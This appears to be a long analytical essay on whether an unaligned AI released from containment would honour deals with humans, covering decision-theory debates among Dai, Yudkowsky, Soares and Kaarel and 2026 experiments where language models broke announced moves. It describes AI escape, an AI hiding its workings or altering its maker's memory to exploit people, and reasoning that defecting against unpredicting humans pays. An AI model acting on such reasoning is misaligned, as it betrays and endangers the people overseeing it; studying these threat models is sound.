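He used Dai as an example, saying that when Dai concluded that smart players should defect in private, Dai was "running a very small and simple computation" about them in his own mind. Dai had treated his conclusion as a fact about smart players that ordinary people would eventually learn. But if Dai reached it by working out what smart players would decide, they should take his reasoning into account when they decide.

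The earlier example of two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048 can make this more persuasive. Suppose someone without a calculator rounds the numbers to 6300 and 1000 and gets 7300. She has computed a different sum, but it is no coincidence that her answer is close to theirs. If the first number had been 9288, she would have got 10,300. Similarly, a person might work out whether an AI would keep a deal without being able to follow most of its thoughts.

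*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that introduced UDT, allows for such partial dependence. Dai counted one program as logically related to another if it always gives the first bit of the other's output, or if the two agree on only some inputs. A keeper's guess about whether an AI will pay is also a guess about a single bit.

Dai applied the theory to a case in which an agent may have to pay even though the prediction is imperfect. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Dai's agent examines how the predictor works and pays if paying makes that prediction sufficiently more likely. With these sums, an increase of just over one percentage point is enough.

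In the smart losers game, a smart player who always cooperates gets 2 a round from people who trust her, and one who defects in private gets 2.5. By being honest she gives up a fifth of the 2.5, the same fraction as a promised share of 0.2. She should be honest if defecting in private would reduce her chance of being trusted by more than a fifth. Yudkowsky expected a much larger reduction, because he thought ordinary players could tell that she would defect.

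### People who cannot do the computation

Dai replied that there had always been plenty of people who couldn't simulate a smart player at all. Such a person's choice doesn't depend on what the smart player decides, so the smart player should defect against him in private. He will become suspicious after a few bad experiences with smart players, even if he knows no game theory.

Yudkowsky answered that if smart players never defected in private, nobody would have these bad experiences, and people who judge only by behavior would have no reason to be prejudiced against smart players. This is a good answer if all the smart players decide in the same way, since their decision then determines the reputation of the whole group. If they decide separately, each can defect and leave the others to bear most of the damage. The answer doesn't help with an AI that takes control after its first deal, because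 nobody will be able to use the experience in later deals.

Dai also argued that honesty in private isn't evolutionarily stable. If a mutation made one smart player defect in private, she would do better than the honest ones and have more descendants. A mutant who was honest in private would have no such advantage in a population of private defectors. Evolution would therefore produce smart players who defect in private, and people who expected this would be right.

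Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not produced TDT but didn't think this counted against it. Evolution could not have produced interstellar travel either, because an organism gains nothing by getting halfway to another star. Organisms don't simulate one another, so natural selection doesn't favor dispositions for being predictable in the way TDT requires. Dai replied that his article was about how intelligence had evolved, which a theory invented so recently could not have affected. He was right about that, but engineers can build an AI that evolution would never have produced. His argument about stability applies to AI systems only if a similar selection process eliminates the ones that keep their word.

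In the most important part of the exchange, Yudkowsky conceded that smart players could still lose if ordinary players couldn't simulate them, wrongly believed the smart players would defect, and knew for certain who they were. He considered this the ordinary players' fault. They would suffer for it too, because a TDT agent that saw someone computing its decision incorrectly would conclude that the person's action did not depend on that decision, and would defect against that person.

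By this standard, Dai's own small computation should not have protected him. Yudkowsky said that Dai had been simulating a smart agent that follows CDT. Dai would therefore have reached the same conclusion whatever TDT agents were going to do. TDT agents would then have had no reason to cooperate with him in private, and would have defected, as he predicted.

### Two AIs that cannot see each other's code

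The two men continued the argument in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, this time about AIs dealing with each other. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs play the prisoner's dilemma once without seeing each other's source code, and each designer receives his own AI's score. Dai expected both designers to want their AIs to defect, because neither designer's choice would depend on the other's. But Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* lists mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma among the theory's results. It seemed to Dai that a designer would have to add an exception to the theory or choose a different theory.

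Yudkowsky thought this argument contradicted itself. Dai had used the same reasoning about both designers to conclude that both would defect, and had then called their choices independent. "You are guessing their source code every time you argue that they'll choose D," Yudkowsky wrote in that discussion, where D stands for defecting. He thought that people model other agents whenever they reason about what someone else will do, and that Dai was wrongly treating such modeling as a formal procedure that required close inspection of the agents' code.

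Yudkowsky supported this with an example in which alien civilizations from different parts of the galaxy meet and trade. If the first three trades all ended in mutual cooperation, he argued, Dai would surely expect the same of the fourth, even though the parties to it had never been in contact with the others. He thought the best explanation was that different species reason in similar ways and so reach the same answer.

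The example shows that we expect distant strangers to behave alike, but not why they would. Evolution might have given most trading species the same cooperative instincts. Their behavior would then be correlated like a love of smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, and an FDT agent would gain nothing by cooperating. If they had all reasoned their way to cooperation instead, the correlation would matter to FDT.

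Yudkowsky's own rule reflects this difference. He wrote that a TDT agent cooperates if choosing to do so makes the other side's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, and defects if the agents' decisions are mostly uncorrelated. Knowing that the other agent follows TDT is not enough by itself, on his account. Another participant in the discussion went further and held that merely knowing another agent exists creates some logical dependence, though he left open how anyone could use so little. Under Yudkowsky's rule, such slight dependence would lead an agent to cooperate only if cooperating meant giving up almost nothing.

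Dai asked what happens when the evidence about an agent's reasoning is easy to fake. He imagined pretending to be a follower of Yudkowsky while secretly building an AI that follows TDT in everything except the prisoner's dilemma, where it defects. Once running, this AI alters his memory so that even he believes he built an honest one. It then exploits all the honest AIs. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible, but only as long as it was rare and nobody could foresee it. If enough designers did the same, TDT agents would come to expect it and stop cooperating, even with each other.

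He also conceded that an agent that starts with CDT and rewrites itself would not end up with pure TDT. If it made the change at seven in the morning, it would cooperate only with those whose beliefs about it depended on its code after seven. It would treat statistics about how agents generally behave as information from before the change, which its new code could not have affected. If an AI came to its decision theory this way, someone who released it because AIs usually keep their word would give it no reason to keep its own.

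### When some agents follow CDT

Dai eventually set out his case in numbered steps. Some designers will build AIs that follow TDT, and others will build AIs that always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. If an AI can't tell which kind it has met, it should cooperate only when enough of the others follow TDT, and how many is enough depends on how much damage a defector can do. Defectors will do better than TDT agents wherever the TDT agents cooperate. Yudkowsky agreed with this part of the argument.

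In the smart losers game, a TDT agent that cooperates gains 2 when it meets another TDT agent and loses 10 when it meets a defector. It should cooperate only if more than five in six of the agents it might meet follow TDT. When nine in ten do, the TDT agents average 0.8 and the defectors average 2.7.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, fourteen years after the exchange, Dai (2023) still listed among the open problems the fact that CDT agents do better than TDT or UDT agents when they are a small, unrecognized minority. He was not sure what this implied. One reply was that you always benefit when other people believe your choice is tied to theirs and you know it isn't, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when everyone thinks you can't. On that reading, the minority's success is not an argument for CDT. It does still give a CDT agent a reason to stay as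 it is.

The harm to a person dealing with an AI depends on why she is suspicious. Suppose she can tell smart agents from ordinary ones but can't tell which decision theory a smart agent follows. If she distrusts all smart agents because CDT agents have cheated her, an honest FDT agent suffers for what the others did. Nothing it decides now would have changed her opinion, so it has no reason to be honest with her.

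Suppose instead that she understands FDT well and believes that nine in ten AIs like this one follow it, while the rest follow CDT. The AI offers her half the universe, and she expects a quarter if she refuses. If FDT recommends keeping deals with people like her, the offer is worth 45% of the universe to her and she accepts. If it recommends breaking them, she works this out, expects nothing from any of these AIs, and refuses. Her decision depends on what FDT recommends, although she has never examined this AI's code and couldn't pick out the one in ten that would cheat her.

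This is probably the best case for the view that a rough guess can bind an AI. Soares asked whether the keeper could read a single AI's code, but this keeper may represent the AI's decision function accurately just by understanding FDT. But the theory tells an agent to pay only those whose decisions depended on its own, so she must correctly work out how the AI will classify her. If the AI's reasoning about that question goes far beyond hers, she may understand the textbook version of FDT and still fail to represent the decision the AI actually makes.

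### What Yudkowsky said he had meant

About fifteen years after the original exchange, Dai brought it up in the comments on Soares's argument. Dai thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was criticizing, and reminded Yudkowsky that he had once held a similar position.

Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced agents friendly to each other, and thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other but not so well with humans. Dai then took the 2009 comment to imply that if smart players would cooperate with ordinary people who didn't wrongly expect defection, humans should be able to cooperate with a superintelligent AI in a single prisoner's dilemma. He took it to imply also that if nobody could work out how to align an AI, people should build an unaligned one anyway, and it should treat them well in return.

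Another commenter objected that this follows only if humanity's decision to build the AI depends on whether the AI would cooperate. He thought it currently doesn't, so the AI would be facing a cooperate-rock, something that cooperates whatever the AI does. If people could reliably predict whether an AI would reward them for building it, and could build one that they predicted would, he expected that AI to trade readily. But like Soares, he suspected that aligning the AI directly might be easier.

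Dai didn't dispute this assessment of humanity's abilities. He pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma was designed so that neither prisoner could respond to the other's choice, and that it was Yudkowsky who had suggested they could, by simulating each other or using logical inference. As Dai remembered their early discussions, Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about people's ability to make such predictions.

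Yudkowsky apologized for the confusion and explained that by a "dumb player" he had meant one who couldn't compute the pseudorandom numbers but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully. "I did not realize we were talking about humans at all," he wrote. Dai pointed out that the article mentions human intelligence at the beginning, and that Yudkowsky's remark about a small computation had been about Dai's own mind.

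The 2009 wording supports Dai's reading of that remark. But other comments from the same year show that Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to reward people just for being trusting. In the discussion of UDT, he warned against building an AI that cooperates with strangers out of a human sense of honor. As he understood honor, such an AI would not check whether the other side's cooperation depended on its own, so a TDT agent would defect against it. The same reasoning applies to a person who releases an AI because trusting it seems decent. Yudkowsky's clarification removes the strongest authority for the idea that an ordinary person's rough guess is enough, though it does not refute the argument about the keeper who understands FDT.

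### What the guess has to get right

The keeper's guess matters to an FDT agent only if her reasoning would have led her to a different guess had the agent decided differently. A guess can be correct without depending on the agent's decision in this way, as with the predictor who goes by eye color.

A keeper can meet this condition without knowing how the AI will escape punishment or what it will do with its own share, just as Yudkowsky's ordinary players didn't know which rounds were private. But she must correctly work out how the AI decides once it no longer faces punishment, including what it will conclude about her. She gets this wrong if she assumes that it considers only the physical effects of its acts, as a CDT agent would, or that it keeps all its promises, which is not how Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT agents.

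We can estimate how often she has to get this right. Suppose that with probability c she works out the AI's decision correctly, and deals only if it will pay. Otherwise her reasoning misses the decision altogether, and she deals with probability t whatever the AI was going to do. Then r1 is c + (1 − c)t and r0 is (1 − c)t, and keeping a promise of share s is better for the AI when

c/(1 − c) > t × s/(1 − s).

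When an AI promises a keeper half in return for its release, how often she must predict it correctly depends on what she does when she can't work out whether it will pay. If she would release it anyway, she must be right more than half the time for the promise to bind it. If she would release it half the time, more than a third is enough, and if she would release it only one time in ten, about 9% is enough. A rough guess can therefore bind an AI to a person who refuses unless she has worked out that it will pay, even if she usually fails to work it out. It does much less to bind the AI to someone who is desperate or easily persuaded.

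These figures depend on c, and nobody knows how large c is when the person is human and the AI is far more intelligent. c could be zero, if she is always computing something else when she thinks she is working out the AI's decision. The theory gives her little help in finding out. Dai pointed out in 2023 that UDT assumes an agent can access its own source code, so that it can treat its connection with other agents as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans have no such access, and he knew of no definitive account of how they should reason about these connections.

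## The view that an agent should honor deals with everyone

If an AI kept its word even to people who couldn't predict it, they would not need to predict it. In *Honorable AI*, Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, argued that some minds would do this and that an agent can have good reasons to become such a mind.

In the deal he had in mind, people make or find an AI about as intelligent as a very capable human. They tell it that humanity will probably soon lose control of the world to some other AI. They offer it half the universe if it prevents anyone from building advanced AI for 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible. If it promises, they release it and let it become more capable. If it declines, they let it live on for a while but pause its world before it can break out.

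Dishonest AIs would make the same promise, so people would have to pick out an honorable one before making the offer. They would still need to ask for the promise, because Kaarel thought even an honorable AI would do much less for people if it had promised them nothing. He called the plan silly but knew of no better one that involved creating an AI more capable than people.

### Announcing that one keeps every deal

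Kaarel argued that an agent would want to announce to everyone that it honors deals even with people who can't predict it. Those people would then bring it offers they otherwise wouldn't make. A false announcement might attract the same offers, but an agent that lies about its own policies will find it hard to think and plan with others, because they can't rely on what it says it would do. So the agent has reason to make the announcement and to make it truthfully, which requires honoring deals with people who can't predict it.

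How strong this reason is depends on how much the lie would cost. Suppose that people can't tell whether the announcement is true, and that it brings the agent a deal with chance r either way. An agent that honors its deals can expect r(1 − s), where s is again the promised share. An agent that makes the same announcement and then reneges can expect r − d, where d is the harm the lie does to its dealings with its peers, measured as a fraction of the gains. Honoring is better when

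d > r × s.

Suppose the announcement gives an AI an even chance of a deal in which it promises half the universe. Honesty is then the better choice only if lying has a downside that matters more to the AI than a quarter of the universe. If the AI promises only one star, almost any downside is enough.

The loss d must also depend on whether the announcement is true. If the agent's peers can't tell whether it is, they will plan with a liar as readily as with an honest agent, and d is zero unless lying damages the agent's own thinking. So someone still has to be able to predict the agent, though it can be a peer instead of the person making the offer. Kaarel admitted that in some settings an agent might be honest with its own community and get away with lying to outsiders. An AI dealing with people could easily be in such a setting, because other AIs that read its mind might not care that it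 cheats people who can't.

### A driver with a microphone

The commenter TsviBT objected that Parfit's driver is very good at predicting what the traveler will do, whereas people are not very good at predicting what an alien will do. Kaarel replied by altering the story in stages. In the first version, the driver reads the traveler's face before they have spoken. In the second, he reads it through binoculars, without the traveler knowing he is there, and drives over only if he is fairly sure that the traveler would pay. Someone who would pay in the original story should presumably pay in these versions too.

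In another version, the traveler waits in the desert and talks to himself honestly about what he would do in strange situations like this one. The driver can't see his face but listens through a long-range microphone. If the driver predicts just as well this way, nothing important has changed. Finally, Kaarel made the driver fallible. The driver hears the traveler explain his principles and can usually tell when people are lying even to themselves. When he is unsure, he leaves them and looks for someone else. Kaarel thought this was close to the position of people who overhear AIs discussing what they would do.

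The altered driver can give a traveler a strong reason to pay. If he rescues 60% of those who would pay and 5% of those who wouldn't, a traveler should keep any promise to pay less than about 92% of what the rescue is worth. But the driver does this by predicting the traveler from honest talk, which depends on whether the traveler will later pay. Kaarel's example therefore supports honoring deals with people who understand very little of an AI's workings but can overhear it being honest. It doesn't support honoring deals with people who would have decided the same way whatever the AI was going to do.

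The traveler must also not suspect that anyone is listening. Kaarel's main example was a set of simulated AI societies that know nothing of the outside world. People would learn to read the AIs' private discussions. Kaarel would try to discard any society that suspected someone outside was looking for honest minds, because its AIs would have a reason to fake honesty. An AI trained on human writing fails this condition because it has read about people trying to find honest AIs.

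TsviBT doubted that even honest private talk would reveal much. Members of a society of very similar minds find it fairly easy to be honorable to each other. They may sincerely describe themselves as honorable to everyone, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat aliens. He thought it more natural for an agent to be honest only with minds that can tell whether it is honest, because this is more profitable. Soares's AI likewise keeps deals only with those who can find its password. Kaarel again replied that lying about one's policies damages cooperation with one's peers, but neither of them estimated the size of the damage.

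### Never lying, and being able to bind oneself

Kaarel also described an honorable agent that doesn't need peers to observe it. It never lies, and it never tries to forget or confuse itself about something so that it can say something false without technically lying. It can also bind itself to do something later by turning itself into an agent that will do it, and it can tell whether it has succeeded.

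When people offer such an AI half the universe for its help, it can truthfully say yes or no. It prefers the deal to staying in the box, so it wants to be able to say yes truthfully. It therefore makes itself into an agent that will keep the deal, says yes, and later keeps its promise. It needs to be honest only with minds about as intelligent as itself, because it makes the promise while it is still at the human level.

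Kaarel thought many people never lie but far fewer can bind themselves in this way, especially for something like a million years of growth and change. He didn't think he could do it himself. He would promise the aliens to press a button a year later, and would do it, but he doubted he could honestly promise centuries of tedious work. He guessed he might manage it after ten years of practice. One commenter thought it was easy enough to never knowingly say anything false, but was less sure about never trying to confuse oneself.

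Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, had made a similar argument in which no one rewrites their mind. A farmer's crops will be ready to harvest next week and his neighbor's the week after. The neighbor will help him only if she expects help in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so returning the favor will take work and gain him nothing. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar. He would do best to assure her sincerely that he will help and then leave without helping, but he can't choose to do both, because an assurance is sincere only if he intends to honor it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and help her, so Gauthier concluded that helping her is rational.

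Gauthier limited this to cases in which the agent can expect to do better by being sincere than by deceiving. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while being ready to break one's promises. Gauthier answered that people are too easy to see through. That may be true of farmers, but it is much less likely to be true of an AI that has practiced deceiving people. Unlike the farmer, Kaarel's agent won't lie even when the lie would succeed, so it needs some reason not to lie besides being bad at it.

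An agent that always keeps its word may also be easy to exploit. Kaarel gave the example of a criminal gang that kidnaps someone and makes him promise at gunpoint to hand over half of everything he ever earns. He thought an agent should consider which policy it would have wanted others to know about beforehand, and should refuse unfair deals so that nobody gains by threatening it. He considered a deal for half the universe fair, but worried that some otherwise honorable AIs might feel entitled to lie if refusing meant people would pause their world.

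Gauthier held that an agent should keep a promise that turns out badly as long as keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had given no assurance at all. A man who offers $100 for something worth that much to him should pay, even if he could have known that the seller would take $50. If he were willing to pay only when his offer still seemed wise, the seller would be foolish to deal with him. A participant in *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings?*, a discussion of a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, likewise thought that oaths would be far too weak if they had an unspoken exception for promises one later finds stupid. By Gauthier's rule, an AI that promises half the universe in exchange for its freedom should keep its promise, because it is still much better off than if it had promised nothing.

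### What decision theory contributes

Kaarel said he deliberately grouped values, decision theory and the limits of small minds together as possible sources of honor, because any of them would do if it produced an honorable AI. But which people the AI would honor deals with depends on the source.

The announcement argument requires a decision theory like FDT or UDT, since a CDT agent ignores offers and trust it has already received. But even FDT and UDT favor breaking a deal if neither the counterparty nor anyone else could have responded to the AI's later choice, so they don't support honoring deals with everyone.

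An AI that never lies and can bind itself doesn't need either theory to keep its deals. Suppose it follows CDT. While it is still in the box, it can see that truthfully saying it will pay would have better effects than truthfully saying it won't, so it makes itself into an agent that will pay. A CDT hitchhiker would gladly sign a binding contract for the same reason, but the AI can bind itself by modifying its own mind. People couldn't check that it had done so, but it would still pay them.

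If the AI is honest and follows FDT, it might not need an ability to bind itself. Suppose a keeper who understands nothing about AIs releases any that promises her half the universe. To a dishonest AI she is a cooperate-rock, because it gets out whether or not it will pay, so r1 and r0 are both 1. But an honest AI that was going to break the deal would have to decline to promise, and she would leave it in the box. Its honesty makes her decision depend on whether it will pay, even though she can't distinguish it from a liar. For an honest AI, then, r1 is 1 and r0 is 0, so under FDT it should pay.

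This works only if the AI in the box correctly predicts what it will decide after its release. Otherwise it could sincerely say yes and then break the deal without having lied. FDT also doesn't make the AI honest. An AI that lied whenever it benefited from lying would lie to this keeper, since she believes everyone. An AI that keeps its word to people who believe everyone must value honesty for its own sake, or have some other reason that doesn't depend on them, such as a reward from an outside observer.

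### Promises that a growing mind may outgrow

TsviBT suspected that human-like honesty comes naturally only to minds with quite narrow limits. Kaarel answered that as a mind grew, it might stop being honest in new dealings with strangers who can't read it, or it might abandon promises it had already made. Only the second would ruin his plan, and he thought it less likely. He also doubted that the AI would have to grow much. He thought a top human who ran 100 times faster and could copy himself might get AI banned in about a year, and that people could make limited self-improvement part of the deal. TsviBT said this might change his mind, but he thought it could be extremely difficult to build an AI specifically at the human level.

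He also thought that a growing mind would often be right to abandon its promises. His example was the Baby-Eaters, imaginary aliens who eat their own young. If they wanted a promise from him and a trick was sure to work, he thought he should probably trick them. He would act as though he were deeply committed to honoring all deals, and once he was smarter, he would check which ones he should keep. He would generally keep commitments to humans, but he attributed this more to his values than to decision theory. He had once gone back on a major commitment after careful thought. He believed that the people he most wanted to cooperate with would still deal with him if they knew why.

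Kaarel replied that the main downside of helping aliens would usually be the resources they used, since most of what they did would be neither very good nor very bad. TsviBT accepted this but said the example was also a reminder that some conflicts are real, and that there may be no agreement every agent would accept.

TsviBT also asked about a case that removes the usual reasons for keeping a deal. Someone has divided the universe with a paperclip maximizer and is deciding whether to keep the agreement. He realizes that he could take back the maximizer's solar system, that this wouldn't mean he had never received his own share, and that all reasonable agents would approve. In what he said was not a full answer, Kaarel suggested that he could commit himself by changing what he cares about, as a person does when committing to become a circus artist or take over the family business. TsviBT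 thought a more competent agent would make commitments that others could read, without changing itself so deeply. He found the kind of commitment Kaarel described beautiful and important, but saw it as a human trait that might also appear in other social species. They ended the discussion without agreeing on this.

TsviBT stipulated that the agent would not have lost its share by betraying, so r1 equals r0 and an FDT agent breaks the agreement. In Kaarel's answer, the agent keeps the agreement only because he gives it a new value. When TsviBT asked whether he should also learn to fool aliens into thinking he was honorable, Kaarel replied that he felt "extremely bad about lying", and bad even about planning when to lie. This suggests that TsviBT was right about where human honor comes from. But it doesn't show that such a value would disappear as a mind grew, and an agent that cares about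 keeping its promises has a reason to preserve that concern when it changes itself.

Parfit's coconut example raises a related doubt about committing in advance. Two people who can't hide their intentions are on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thought it would plainly be irrational to refuse and die, even though becoming someone who ignores threats had been reasonable. A UDT agent would refuse if ignoring all threats had looked like the best policy beforehand. People who find this absurd may feel the same about an AI that gives away half the universe because of a policy it chose while in a box.

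### How common honorable minds might be

Kaarel roughly estimated how often a mind would be honorable enough for his deal. He imagined picking a random planet where creatures of human intelligence have evolved, then picking one of those creatures at random. He guessed that on at least one such planet in 100, the creatures are at least as well suited to the deal as humans are. He also guessed that at least 100 living humans, or about one in 10⁸, would keep such a promise to aliens. Multiplying 10⁻² by 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻¹⁰.

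Both inputs are guesses. Kaarel didn't know of anyone he was more than 90% sure would make and keep the promise, though he thought he could find someone. He later told TsviBT that there were probably fewer than 100,000 suitable people and perhaps fewer than 100. He said a figure of 10⁻¹⁵ wouldn't make him think much worse of the plan, because he mainly wanted to compare honor with other traits that would make an AI safe. He thought a randomly chosen creature was far less likely to share human values, or to accept correction from whoever was simulating its world, than to be honorable. TsviBT agreed about human values but suspected that making an AI honorable involves much of the difficulty of making one that accepts correction.

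Another commenter thought that between one creature in 1,000 and one in ten million would be honorable, since many species would be better than humans at reading each other's minds. But creatures that became honorable because others could read their minds might keep their word only to those who can, which is the boundary TsviBT expected.

If honorable minds are this rare, a test for them must almost never pass a dishonorable one. Suppose one mind in 10¹⁰ is honorable and always passes, and one in a million of the others passes too. For each honorable mind that passes, about 10,000 others do as well. Kaarel wanted to push the rate of false passes below 10⁻¹⁰ by studying the creatures' records of keeping promises and reading their essays on problems like Parfit's hitchhiker. A commenter distrusted essays because he thought people write them partly for status and have little insight into what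 they would do. He suggested putting an AI in other strange situations to check whether it acts as it said it would in its essays, which researchers can do thousands of times with copies that don't remember earlier trials. The discussion also mentioned an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in which people who only ticked a box promising to be nice were no nicer afterwards, though promises made in open conversation did have an effect.

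The estimate applies only to evolved creatures. Kaarel thought honorable minds might be rarer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ among AIs that developed by playing with mathematics and technology, which he considered a plausible way for people to build the first human-level AI. He expected adding some training on tests of integrity would mostly produce AIs that looked honorable but didn't act honorably when it mattered.

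### Why people have a sense of honor

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, give an evolutionary explanation of why people sometimes keep promises when they could profit by breaking them. People who make deals repeatedly benefit from being known to keep their word. But these benefits lie far in the future, and genes that make someone keep a promise only when their reputation is at stake don't evolve easily. It was easier for humans to evolve a general distaste for lying and cheating, which they feel even when nobody will find out.

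Researchers disagree about why people are good to strangers. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travelers who tip a waiter in a country they will never visit again. In a laboratory version called the dictator game, one person divides real money with an anonymous stranger and often gives some away. Some theorists explain this generosity by competition between groups, which favored groups with cooperative genes or norms. Whichever explanation is right, human honor came from a long history of living together, which an AI doesn't go through in training.

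Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect an AI to get the practical benefits that honor gives people, such as a protected reputation while that matters, without acquiring the emotion. They doubt that gradient descent, the process that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, would find the shortcut evolution found. If training did give an AI some preference about promises, they expect it would be a strange one that a superintelligence could satisfy without making people happy or free.

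They also point out that human honor is limited. Every known culture has the idea of a promise, but not all expect people to keep promises to strangers. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and many rulers have betrayed the backers who brought them to power, though others rewarded even foreign supporters generously. An AI that people have released would have more power over them than any of these rulers had, so even an AI with an average human's sense of honor might not be safe to deal with.

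This explanation is broadly consistent with Kaarel's estimate, because he also thought that honor of the required kind was rare among humans and would probably be rarer among AIs built by ordinary methods. That is why he wanted to create it by running and studying many evolutions. But developers train AI systems on a great deal of human writing, from which the systems can learn habits they would never have evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that weaker AIs might keep deals because they have learned to talk like honorable humans, but they expect this to fail in a superintelligence.

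Experiments with language models suggest that any habit of honoring deals is still unreliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which move they had publicly announced in a one-off game, then let them choose privately. The models made a different move in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had chosen the announcements, so a model might reasonably not have treated them as binding, and some of the changes did not harm the group.

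*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which three models played ten rounds of several games. In each round they formed a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. When they broke their word, they had usually planned to from the start. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the same model could always keep its word in one game and break it almost every time in another. An AI whose honesty varies this much between simple games is not honorable in Kaarel's sense, since his deal would put it in a situation unlike any it had met before.

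## The view that other observers make honoring worthwhile

An AI that doesn't value honesty might still keep a promise to someone who can't predict it, if others can predict it and care how it treats such people. Kaarel's agent had to be truthful because its peers would rely on what it said about its policies. The observers in this argument instead look at how an agent treats people in its power. They deal only with agents that treat such people well, or they reward agents for doing so.

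Until now we have assumed that breaking the deal would not affect the AI's dealings with anyone else. Soares conceded that an FDT agent could behave differently if it did. Suppose the agent expects 10% of its opponents in one-off prisoner's dilemmas to be cooperate-rocks. The other 90% cooperate with an agent only if it cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a rock. Soares agreed that an FDT agent cooperates with rocks in that world.

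### How many observers it takes

In Dai's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, exploiting a cooperator gives 3 and mutual defection gives nothing. Suppose cooperate-rocks have weight x in the population, and everyone else checks how an agent treats rocks. An agent that cooperates with everybody always gets 2. One that exploits rocks gets 3 from them and nothing from the others, so it averages 3x and does better only if x is more than two thirds. In Soares's example x is 0.1, so with these payoffs the exploiter averages 0.3.

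Many opponents might not care about rocks. PrudentBot, which exploits them itself, will cooperate with a copy of itself that does the same. Let y be the weight of the opponents who check, and suppose that everyone who is neither a rock nor a checker cooperates with any agent that cooperates with them. The exploiter then averages 3x + 2(1 − x − y), which exceeds 2 when

x > 2y.

The indifferent opponents don't affect the choice, because both policies get 2 from them. So an agent should cooperate with rocks if there is more than one checker for every two rocks, even if both are rare.

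The checkers also need a way to find out what the agent does. The rock's choice doesn't depend on what the agent will do, so honoring the deal is worthwhile only if the checkers' choices do. One commenter on Soares's argument pointed out that players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can't see how their opponents treat third parties.

Soares argued that in the real world x and y should measure resources. A paperclip maximizer values each dealing by the paperclips it yields, so a keeper who can give it half the universe outweighs any number of aliens with little to offer. If it would gain half a universe by betraying her, honoring the deal is worthwhile only if the observers who object can deprive it of more than that. Soares doubted that all the aliens it might ever trade with would together offer so much. He also doubted that many would object, since he saw no particular virtue in cooperating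 with a rock. He added that if many species release AIs as carelessly as he expects people to, a policy of exploiting those species is worth even more. He concluded that FDT agents will in practice defect against rocks.

He was less sure how much of its workings an AI would hide to exploit its keeper. Hiding them might put off aliens who had trouble understanding the AI, and he didn't know how the benefits and drawbacks would balance. But he would be surprised if alien superintelligences refused to deal with it for that reason.

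Another commenter questioned Soares's estimate of what aliens could offer, because it depends on how far their goals conflict with the AI's. If the AI wants to fill all of space with one tiny shape, any space the aliens give it is space they can't use. If it mainly wants some tiny shape not to exist, the aliens could keep that shape out of vast regions while giving up almost nothing, and their offers might be worth many universes to the AI. Soares's conclusion about large promises seems right for a paperclip maximizer, but nobody knows what an unaligned AI would want.

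### What aliens would be paying for

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens who could see how it had treated its makers. If they preferred to trade with AIs that had kept their deals, even an AI that followed causal decision theory would keep its deals to protect its reputation.

Aliens who liked people could give an AI a reason to preserve them in some form without giving it a reason to hand over the share it had promised. Soares thought an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would buy the scans and give the people somewhere to live. He didn't count this as people trading with the AI, since it would depend entirely on the aliens' compassion. Such aliens would pay even an AI that had never promised anything, and stored scans might satisfy them.

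Some people hope for help from aliens the AI could never meet, perhaps in other universes. In what decision theorists call acausal trade, the aliens and the AI would each predict the other's actions and do something the other wanted. Soares thought this would take too many resources to secure a large share of a universe. To get half a universe from a paperclip maximizer, the aliens would have to make about half a universe's worth of paperclips, and the place where that would take the fewest resources is the universe the AI already controls. Aliens who wanted flourishing civilizations could support them with fewer resources in universes where friendly AIs were already in charge. One commenter suspected that such trades would take few extra resources. Another pointed out that aliens with frightening values might also offer trades, and might have their own plans for human bodies and minds.

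### Simulators, threats and offers

An AI might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers want to see how it treats people. Soares saw no particular reason to expect the makers to reward the AI for kindness. They might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skillfully, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. If present-day people had built the simulation, he thought the AI would know when it had reached the real world, because it would find far more computing power there and the first convincing explanation of how it came to exist.

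He then considered a plan in which people run the simulations later, using the half of the universe that the AI gives them. They run many copies of the AI and reward the copies that hand over half, so the AI can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. Suppose the reward is 1% of the universe. If the AI keeps everything, people never get the resources to run any copies, so it must be the original, and it has the whole universe. If it hands over half, it can expect the other half plus the reward, or 51% of the universe. Any reward that leaves people with something makes handing over half worse for the AI than keeping everything, because the reward comes out of what the AI gave them.

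In another version, the AI cares only about its own reward signal. In the few futures where people survive, they run enormous numbers of copies of the AI and set the reward to zero for every copy that betrays them. Soares called this a threat, because people would be spending resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its behavior. He expected an FDT agent to refuse, since agents that give in to threats get threatened more.

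People might be stubborn enough to carry out the threat even though it didn't work. Soares thought an FDT agent could give in to them if this would not encourage anyone else. But he expected other agents to make themselves equally stubborn, and hide the evidence, if this let them extort resources. So, as with the rocks, how an AI should treat one unusual counterparty depends on who else it expects to meet.

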